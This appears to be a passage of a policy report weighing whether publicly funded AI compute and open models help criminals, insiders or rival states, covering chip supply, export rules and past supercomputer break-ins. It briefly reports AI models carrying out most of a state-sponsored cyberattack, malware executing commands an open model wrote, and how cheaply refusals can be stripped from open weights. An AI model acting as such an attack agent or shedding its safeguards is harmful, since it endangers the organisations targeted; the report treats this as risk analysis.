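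If they are, the additional danger comes from the new models, not from more chips. A group could use more compute to fine-tune a model, but OpenAI's simulated attacker, with at least $1 million of GPU time, made only limited gains in biology. Specialised design models are a possible exception. A small team that already had a laboratory and skilled virologists might be held back by a lack of compute if it wanted to train its own model. But Puri notes that someone with a virus design would still need a laboratory to make it, so even this team would have to overcome the obstacles that stopped Aum.

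Lone attackers have less money and usually choose simpler weapons. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel and injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. The attack required materials and some knowledge, but no more AI than an ordinary chatbot account provides.

### Attackers who run many agents

The best argument that compute will hold attackers back is that it will limit how many attacks they can carry out. If an AI agent can carry out an attack alone, the number of attacks depends on how many agents a criminal group can afford to run rather than how many skilled people it can recruit. *a year to fix security*, a personal blog post, argues that this has already happened, because anyone with modest savings can run GLM-5.3-flash, a small open model, day and night, and the model can find and exploit flaws with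 almost no human involvement.

That goes further than the evidence from Lawfare, but British officials also worry about scale. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, warned in November that long-tolerated weaknesses "can now be discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as quickly as the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in attacks.

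Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to break into a company costs $168 and has a 1% chance of success. Someone with $1,680 can make ten attempts and has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The smallest British grant, 10,000 GPU-hours, is worth $27,400 at October's lower price. It would pay for 163 attempts, raising the chance to about 80%. This rise of 70 percentage points is far more than the 10 points in the high case of the risk formula in the second section.

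The example probably overstates the effect. It treats the attempts as independent, but a hundred companies with the same good defences might all stop the same model. Noisy attacks also give defenders a chance to warn each other. A break-in makes no money until somebody sells the data or collects a ransom, which still takes people and time.

A criminal who makes money can buy more compute. If a success in the example earned $50,000, the average return on a $168 attempt would be $500, and one success would pay for about 300 more attempts. The grant would then mainly make the first success come sooner. Attackers who want to destroy data or shut down services earn nothing to reinvest, so a fixed budget could hold them back for much longer. Among non-state actors, a politically motivated group with little money but a capable open model may be the most likely to be held back by a lack of compute.

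Puri accepts that limits on compute can reduce the scale of some attacks, such as mass surveillance and automated drone swarms. For other attacks, scale is a poor measure of harm, since one dangerous pathogen could do more damage than a million phishing emails.

### The university insider

A researcher with a public allocation could in principle run those agents for free. They have already passed the eligibility check and may not need to write a false proposal, since real research on AI agents can use the same models and software.

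Insiders sometimes misuse public supercomputers. In 2014, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used over $150,000 worth of computing at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The computing cost at least 15 times what the bitcoin was worth, so the mining was profitable only because the researcher didn't pay for it. Free compute could also make low-profit cyberattacks worthwhile, so a grant could add risk even though anyone can rent chips. The damage to victims can be much larger than the attacker's profit.

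But insiders who want to cause serious harm are extremely rare. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins already had the skill, the material and the laboratory. Thousands of other scientists had similar training and did nothing of the kind, seemingly because they lacked the intent more than anything else.

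Attackers would also find it hard to stay hidden. The cluster's records connect each job with a named user, and an attack launched from a university's network would lead investigators back to the university. Many clusters also restrict their computing nodes' internet access. Work that stays on the cluster, such as searching software for flaws, would be harder to distinguish from legitimate security research.

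The size of a job won't reveal much either. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, at least about as much as the botnet's posts. Puri also says that every ordinary workload in the study needed more compute than all of the harmful campaigns, but the paper's own figures include an exception, since a day's transcription at a call centre takes at most 10^14 FLOP, about a hundredth of what the smallest version of the botnet would need. Even so, an insider could hide any of the four campaigns in a normal research allocation.

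An insider with cloud credits for a commercial model has fewer options than one with direct access to chips. The model's developer can keep its safeguards on and see unusual activity, as it can with any other customer. On a public cluster, the insider can load an open model that no longer refuses requests, and only the cluster's staff can notice.

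## Which rival states are short of compute, and could they use another country's?

China's AI development is limited by a shortage of compute, which is true of very few criminals. China has skilled developers, money and plentiful electricity, but American export controls limit its supply of chips, so more chips would probably give it better models. Its shortage is so large, though, that a foreign research cluster could fill very little of it. Russia, Iran and North Korea appear to have far less compute than China, and their known AI-assisted operations have relied on models that others trained.

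### How much compute China has

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Pilz and colleagues put China at 15% in early 2025, but counted only the large supercomputers they could identify. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

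Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the median is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

China can't easily make up the difference itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would make Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this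 memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and chip data that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. It also needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025.

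China may soon have a much larger data centre than Horinger. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would power nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents. But the report relies on one unnamed source and doesn't give the number of chips running.

### What Chinese developers are short of

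Even Horinger could support a large training run. If all its chips could work together at 30% utilisation, they would deliver 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, over 30 times what training Kimi K2.5 took. Chinese developers are therefore more likely to lack compute for their other work, such as testing ideas, generating synthetic data and serving customers, than for one large training run.

Company accounts support this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, about 23% of it on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, at least 23 times as much as either.

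Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek says the model has less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. Developers have an incentive to blame chips for their models' weaknesses, but the spending figures suggest that the shortage is real.

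A shortage of compute hasn't left Chinese developers far behind. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail closed ones by four to ten months. Scarcity gives developers a reason to find methods that need less compute. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it perform like models three or four times as large.

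### The American rule on overseas data centres

Until recently, Chinese companies could get around much of the shortage by renting compute abroad. American law restricted sending advanced chips to China but generally let Chinese customers use them in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Russian technology site ServerNews' summary of a South China Morning Post article, put the compute China accessed this way at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

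Three weeks after that forecast, the US government moved to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. The bureau says this computing power could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

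The rule also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

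That limit is low for a frontier developer, but 760 H100s at 30% utilisation could still match the compute used to pretrain Motif 3 in under two months. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a company could seemingly rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for experiments and for serving users, which account for much of the shortage.

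Moonshot responded to the rule within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late November's price for B200s, that money would have rented about 1,800 chips for a year.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

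These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has not lost all its access, but they are unusually direct evidence of a compute constraint. Moonshot has the staff, methods and data to build strong models, yet its own people seem to think that losing chips would roughly halve the pace of its releases.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia's best-known AI computers are small and old. The internet company Yandex had built three by 2021, and Sberbank opened another that year. Together, the four have about 4,600 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to some 1,400 H100s. Russia has probably acquired many more chips since, despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers within five months. If each server had eight AI chips, the shipments would have included about 8,900. Russian companies train their own models, and Sberbank released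 one with about 700 billion parameters in November 2025.

Iran's fastest publicly known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of about 0.56 × 10^15 operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 chip has a higher peak speed, though for a different kind of arithmetic. Iran may have newer machines it hasn't disclosed.

North Korea publishes no figures, but it probably isn't short of money for chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At October's lower rental price, that would rent over 60,000 H100s for a year. North Korea would have more trouble finding someone willing to rent to it.

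All three countries are under American arms embargoes, so the November rule affects their companies too. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify the end users behind customers in countries including Russia and Iran.

Rival states' hackers and propagandists have so far mostly used existing models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and writing scripts. A year later, Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest state-backed users of its Gemini model. North Korean workers used Anthropic's Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open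 models on an American hosting service, then ran the commands the model wrote. The team linked the malware to Russian military intelligence.

Even China, which can train strong models, has used foreign ones for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model carried out most of the operation.

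These reports can't rule out secret training, because AI companies see only what happens on their own services and most of these cases are at least a year old. The NCSC also thinks highly capable states could build their own offensive models. But none of these operations required a training run. A state that wanted to hide its activity from American companies could run an open model on a server with eight H100s, which even North Korea could obtain.

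### Routes through a foreign public cluster

Chinese companies' known sources of foreign compute are commercial suppliers. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of buying restricted servers and using others in Thailand, "likely" to train its models (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks before the November rule, the company was reportedly looking for chips at European cloud providers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

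Intermediaries often hold the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another firm, Speedmatrix, ran chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. American officials have also examined whether Chinese companies got restricted chips through overseas subsidiaries. In May, the Commerce Department said that such purchases had needed licences since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

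There seems to be no public case of a rival state training a large model on another country's public cluster. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because programmes rarely publish detailed records of what their users ran. But people have used each of the possible routes for other purposes.

A visiting researcher can get a legitimate account through a host university. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in 2018 that China's military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden their military affiliation. NAIRR and EuroHPC check where an applicant's institution is based, which wouldn't reveal that a member of a British or German research group also works for a foreign army.

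The foreign partner in a joint project may not need an account on the cluster, because its collaborators can run the work and send back the trained model. Staff there would see an ordinary job from a known user, so only a check on the project's partners would reveal the foreign partner's involvement.

A front company could apply to a scheme for small businesses, such as EuroHPC's Fast Lane. It would have to be registered and propose a believable project, but the companies that rent or buy chips for Chinese customers have already had to make similar arrangements to get far more compute.

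Remote accounts can pass from one person to another. In one American case, North Korean workers got jobs at more than 300 companies with the help of a woman in Arizona who kept their work laptops in her home. People who can pass an employer's checks might also pass a university's. But they could get compute more easily by paying an intermediary. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account, through a Chinese reseller, to use A100 and H100 chips. At October's price, that sum would buy about 10,000 H100-hours, as many as the smallest British grant provides.

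The table compares amounts of compute. It shows the largest British grant, spread over six months, and converts Moonshot's deal to compute at the price of a one-year rental.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Largest British grant | 320 |
| Limit in the American rule | 760 |
| Grant to each Korean team, early 2026 | 1,700 |
| Moonshot's cancelled Indonesian deal | about 4,000 |
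| All of Isambard-AI | about 5,400 |
| Horinger | 81,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Chinese rentals abroad, 2026 | 1 million |
| All compute in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |

China's own chips could supply as much compute as the largest British grant in about 40 minutes. Even if Chinese agents took over all of Isambard-AI, they would add about 0.3% to China's supply of compute. A single laboratory might gain more relative to its needs, since a Chinese university group can be short of chips while Alibaba has plenty. But that group could also rent what it needs, and the American rule doesn't stop it from renting a few hundred chips at a small data centre.

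Iran or North Korea would gain more from foreign public compute. The largest British grant could provide more compute than any AI computer that either country has disclosed. An expert team could use it to train a general model of roughly Motif 3's size, but the team would do better to download a stronger model. The grant would be more useful for training a specialised scientific model that nobody has published, or for running many hacking agents on hardware that no AI company monitors. The cluster's staff could still notice the agents' traffic.

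Larger public machines will make a small leak more serious. One percent of a 100,000-chip gigafactory would be 1,000 chips, probably equivalent to 2,000 to 3,000 H100s. That would be about 0.1% of China's compute, but more than the capacity of the four Russian machines from 2021 combined. Companies will run the gigafactories and sell time on them, so they will also have to decide whether to serve customers like Moonshot, which reportedly approached European clouds. The American rule covers its listed chips wherever they are, so an operator would need a licence to give a Chinese company more than the limit.

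### What states subsidise at home

A state can gain much more capability by subsidizing its own developers than by covertly using another country's compute. China plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026). That is roughly eight times the planned cost of Europe's seven gigafactories. The recipients include some of the world's best developers, who don't have to hide or disguise their work.

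Money can't immediately overcome a shortage of chips. If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make a year, a subsidy mainly affects who gets them and at what price. It adds compute only if it pays for more chip and memory production, brings in more smuggled chips or puts idle machines to use. Chinese media reported in 2025 that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused, partly because local governments had built centres that didn't suit AI developers. Demand has grown a lot since, so that figure is probably much lower now.

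Export policy could change China's position faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Together, those chips would have the same peak speed as about 550 Isambard-AI supercomputers.

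## Do openly released, publicly funded models help people who never had an allocation?

Publicly funded language models have so far done very little to help outsiders cause harm, because people could already download better open models for free. That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Fraud in small languages and specialised biological models may already be exceptions.

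Checks on who gets an allocation don't limit who can use the results. A funded team may be harmless, but once it publishes its weights, code and data, anyone can use them. Its engineers can also take what they learned to another employer.

### What the programmes ask for

South Korea has the clearest open-release requirement. Kan and colleagues report that teams in its contest must open-source all their technical components, and the four teams then competing published their newest models in July. Some of the contest's expert reviewers reportedly worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad. Kan and colleagues find this puzzling, since the technology had to be public anyway. The worry makes more sense if it was about the engineers who built the model, because their experience isn't released with it.

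EuroHPC's requirement to publish results is looser, and a paper without weights might satisfy it. The Swiss team went much further, releasing Apertus with its data pipelines, training code and evaluation metrics. Coles and colleagues offer their account of the engineering as a blueprint for other computing centres.

### When a release adds something

A new model makes misuse easier only if it beats the open frontier, the most capable open-weight models available at the time, in some way that matters to an attacker. It might be more capable, run on cheaper hardware, write better in some language, lack safeguards that other models have, or come with a looser licence. These advantages determine the share of malicious users who have no equally good alternative, which is a term in the publication-risk formula from the second section. Any advantage ends when someone else publishes a model that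 matches it.

Missing safeguards and loose licences matter least. Removing a model's refusals costs almost nothing, and criminals can ignore a licence.

### Motif 3

Motif 3 is the strongest candidate among the publicly funded models, although its preview version scored below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on general ability. *Motif 3* compares the finished model with five others, but not with those two. The table shows some of the results.

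| Test | Motif 3 | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) | 74.9 | 75.0 (Qwen 3.7 Max) |
| ITBench-AA (diagnosing faults in server systems) | 51.5, on the public questions only | 42.5 (Qwen 3.7 Max) |
| τ³-Banking (using a bank's tools and documents) | 35.3 | 30.1 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 76.2 | 80.4 (Qwen 3.7 Max) |
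| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 92.9 (MiniMax-3) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 40.6 | 53.5 (Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7 Max) |

Motif 3 came last of the six models on both science tests, so it was probably not the best open model for anyone interested in biological weapons. Its usefulness for hacking is less clear. It was nearly the best at working at a command line, which is close to what an intruder does, but training on similar practice tasks may have raised its scores on agent tests. Government testers have shown that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can attack simulated company networks, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of Motif 3.

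Its small size is a clearer advantage. At half a byte per parameter, Motif 3 takes up 157 gigabytes and fits on four H100s. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), so it needs 1,400 gigabytes, or three servers with eight H100s each. At October's lower price, renting the H100s costs $11 an hour for Motif 3 and $66 for Kimi K3. However, MiniMax-3 would also fit on four H100s. It did better than Motif 3 on science and office work, but scored only 65.2 on the command-line test.

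Motif 3 may therefore have been the best open model for command-line work that could run on four H100s, at least for a while. This would have helped only an attacker who wanted to run a model privately, had few chips and couldn't manage with a slightly weaker model. Anyone else could have paid a hosting company to run a larger model.

Motif Technologies also published the base model, which has had no instruction or safety training. Anyone can download it under the permissive MIT licence. The company warns that the model may not refuse unsafe requests, and leaves safety measures to users. An expert attacker might like having no safety training to undo, but a novice would find the model awkward because it continues text instead of following instructions.

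Base models similar to Motif's already existed. Moonshot published the Kimi K2 base model in July 2025 and reported a score of 69.2 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 68.6 for Motif's model. These scores depend on the test method, but people seem to have had an equally good base model for a year.

### Apertus and published recipes

Apertus is far too weak to add any general capability. Its training recipe is fully documented, which is unusual because most developers publish weights without the data or code. But Ai2 had already published its training data for the stronger OLMo models. People without an allocation can't afford to repeat the Apertus training run, and a state that can afford it would do better to copy a more successful model.

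Motif's account of its post-training could be more useful to outsiders, because they could apply the same methods to a stronger downloaded model for much less than the cost of pretraining. But much of the software came from Nvidia's free reinforcement learning tools, and DeepSeek and others had already published many of the ideas.

### Small languages and specialised models

Publicly funded models are most likely to outperform the best open models in languages that large companies neglect. TildeOpen made far fewer errors than Gemma 2 in some smaller European languages. A scammer who writes to people in Latvia could benefit from that, since fraud doesn't require a model that is good at other tasks.

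The advantage may not have lasted, since Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and the newer Gemma 3 slightly outscored Apertus on translation between EU languages. It will probably last longer for the hundreds of less common languages in Apertus's training data. Speakers of those languages may have had some protection from automated fraud because few models wrote their language well. They also have the most to gain from a model that writes it well, and there are few possible victims.

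Far fewer teams build specialised scientific models, so a publicly funded team could easily publish the best open model in its field. If a university group trained a model like Evo 2 but included viruses that infect humans in the training data, and published it, the model could surpass existing open models in a hazardous respect, even if the grant was small. A funder should therefore apply the test separately to each field.

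### If the Chinese supply stopped

Most of the leading general-purpose open models are Chinese. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the past year, according to the site's figures as cited by Xinhua, China's state news agency. When the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, only two closed models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis' tests.

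Some licences are getting stricter. Kan and colleagues report that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. Kimi K2's licence only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The new terms may push honest companies towards other models, but they won't stop a criminal from running the downloaded weights.

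Export controls could matter more. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions or bans on exports of 23 AI technologies. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that quotes the official documents, the draft would restrict models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on major public tests. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The ranking rule could also cover smaller models. Motif 3 ranked tenth in August, so a Chinese model of the same quality might have needed a licence.

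The draft exempts only technology that is already public. A new open release of a restricted model would still need a licence, although the commerce ministry lists such releases among the cases for automatic licensing. The draft would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

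Chinese companies have so far kept publishing models. DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly completed the registration that the ministries already require, though registration is not a licence. In November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model. If so, the model is well above the proposed size limit.

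Still, the controls would give the Chinese government a way to stop particular releases. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials had earlier discussed options as strict as keeping the most capable future models inside China. One of the commerce ministry's concerns is AI that writes malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry might therefore first block the models that are best at hacking, the ones that would matter most here.

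Little would change immediately if the Chinese releases stopped, because nobody can withdraw weights people have already downloaded. A publicly funded model would start to add general capability once it overtook the last Chinese release. South Korea's planned frontier project aims to match China's best open models and would have 10,000 new chips, so it could plausibly overtake that last release within a year or two of starting.

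The effect on risk could be large. In the second section's example, one of 100 malicious users had no equally good alternative, and the extra model added 0.01 expected successful attacks. If all 100 lacked such an alternative, the same model would add 1 expected successful attack.

Private companies might fill the gap first, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so others have plenty of chips to train open models. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open models. Kan and colleagues argue that without a broad range of AI developers, Nvidia could end up depending on a handful of customers. But its own best open model scored below Motif 3 in August, so a publicly funded team could well fill the gap before private companies do.

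### Publishing or holding back

Many governments fund models to avoid depending on a few foreign suppliers. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and they expect access to frontier models to become more restricted. In their view, a country can fully escape this dependence only by training its own model and running it on its own chips. Independence is a good reason to own a model's weights, but not necessarily to publish them worldwide. A government could give them only to domestic companies and universities, although each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

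Scrutiny and defence are better reasons to publish a model. Outside researchers can look for faults in an open model and test safeguards on it. A hospital can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to an outside company. The hospital also avoids the safeguards on closed models, which Kan and colleagues say often block harmless work.

A public model helps defenders or attackers only if it serves their purpose better than the models they can already download. Motif 3 probably adds little for either group. Apertus has a clearer benefit because researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training data, and it is too weak to add much danger.

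The main argument against releasing models openly is that publication is permanent and safeguards are easy to remove. A funder that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't do much about it, so hazard testing has to come first.

Motif trained its model to respond safely to harmful requests, but its published evaluation covers skills such as coding, science and office work. It has no dedicated test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for both before releasing it. Safety researchers, including the team that used Isambard to attack its own filtered models, have done some of the most relevant work on public machines.

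Basic hacking tests would cost little compared with training. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 attempts would cost $4,600, while the compute for Motif 3 cost about $15 million. Staff and biology experts would add to the cost of testing, but a programme that can pay for a large model can afford them.

Funders could require these tests before a team publishes a large general model or a specialised biological one. If the model were no more hazardous than existing open models, the team could publish it immediately. Otherwise, the team could give it to vetted testers first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or let people use it through a service without downloading it, as Heim and Anderljung proposed for the American programme in 2022. South Korea would have to change its contest rules to allow this, because they make open release a condition of support.

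## Can intruders take over public research computers for AI work?

Intruders have broken into public research computers for over twenty years, and in November 2026 some got into a Japanese centre that runs a large AI cluster. They have mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or something to brag about. There seems to be no public case of anyone training a harmful model on a hijacked research machine. Stealing enough chip time to train a strong model would be very hard to hide, though a few days on a few dozen chips might go unnoticed.

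### Stolen passwords and free bitcoin

Between 2003 and 2005, an intruder known as Stakkato broke into more than 1,000 sites over 18 months, including supercomputers, universities and military systems. According to Nixon's *Our Current Threat Environment* (2013), Stakkato usually logged in with a user's stolen password, took control of the machine through a known but unpatched flaw, and recorded other users' passwords to reach the next site. The intrusions caused millions in damage. The culprit was a 16-year-old from Uppsala, who got a suspended sentence because of his age and had to pay damages. American prosecutors later charged him over intrusions at NASA and the theft of trade secrets from Cisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*.

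The same methods still worked in 2011. An intruder spent at least three weeks inside Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo, and replaced its login program with one that recorded passwords. Nixon traced the break-in to the account of a user at a European astrophysics centre, where outsiders already controlled many machines. He blamed stolen or weak login details for 90% of incidents in research computing.

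Cryptocurrency gave people a reason to misuse research computers for their processing power. Some of these people were insiders, like the American researcher mentioned earlier who mined bitcoin at two universities. In 2018, Russia arrested engineers who had tried to mine cryptocurrency on a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov. Security staff noticed when the engineers connected the supercomputer to the internet.

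American prosecutors have also charged two outsiders, both Canadian men, with hijacking university supercomputers for years to mine the cryptocurrency Electroneum (Kovacs, 2026, *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers*). Basis Desk's *US Extradites Canadian Suspect in University Cryptojacking* (2026), an AI-written news item, dates the alleged mining to 2016–2019 and adds that the men collected login details. If the charges are true, intruders can steal research computing for years. Stopping them can also be disruptive. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, reported that a Canadian university shut down its whole network in November 2018 to end a mining attack.

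### The wave of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into computers at nearly a dozen research centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, was offline from 11 to 21 May. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* lists shutdowns at Jülich and Dresden, and says the Swiss centre that later trained Apertus cut off outside access. Operators also took Isambard (the predecessor of Isambard-AI) offline, though they found no evidence of a break-in.

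The intruders moved between centres through the accounts of researchers who used several machines. Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, describes it in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. The attack on Bath's cluster began around 3 May, but staff didn't hear of trouble elsewhere until 11 May. They shut the cluster down two days later, and it was offline for nine days. Warnings had travelled slowly between centres. Word from Jülich reached ARCHER's operators through the manufacturer's German office and then its British one.

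Recovery took a lot of work. ARCHER's staff reset every password and login key, restored files and scanned the rest for tampering. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) shows that routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because all users had to set up their logins again.

It's still unclear what the intruders wanted. The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, warned that a group was using academic machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that the University of Edinburgh, which ran ARCHER, denied reports of mining there. EGI described two incidents that might not be connected, so there may have been two groups. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, and says the academic community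 still doesn't know which flaw gave the intruders full control.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Intruders broke into South Africa's Lengau supercomputer in late May 2026. According to *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the science minister blamed weaknesses in an ageing system, parts of which the manufacturers no longer fully support. The article's keywords include mining malware, so the intruders may have been after computing power.

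The November attack on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer was more serious. It took place between 10 and 13 November, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). The intruders got into the internal network through a public web page that showed the machine's status. They took a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, shut the machine down early on 14 November.

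The intruders also took 430 login keys that users had stored on Fugaku for reaching other supercomputers and cloud services. Of these, 233 had no passphrase, so anyone with the files could use them. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the intruders had already tried some keys on other systems. Kyoto University quickly added a second login check to protect its supercomputer.

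Fugaku was still offline on 22 November, with no restart date. It costs about 14 billion yen ($88 million) a year to run, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese report based on Nikkei Asia. That is about $240,000 a day, though the machine uses less electricity when idle.

The same centre runs RIKYU, an AI cluster with 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to RIKEN (2026). Together they are about as fast as 3,500 H100s. The intruders may have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users, but RIKEN hasn't reported that the intruders ran anything on its chips, so this isn't a known theft of AI compute.

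### Why research machines are exposed

Research computers are meant to be used by people from outside the centres that run them. Fugaku had 4,222 registered users, and many researchers have accounts at several centres. They often log in with SSH keys, which are files that work like passwords. The operator of one machine can't tell whether a user has protected their key on another. A user's files also often list the other machines they connect to, so an intruder can use them to find further targets.

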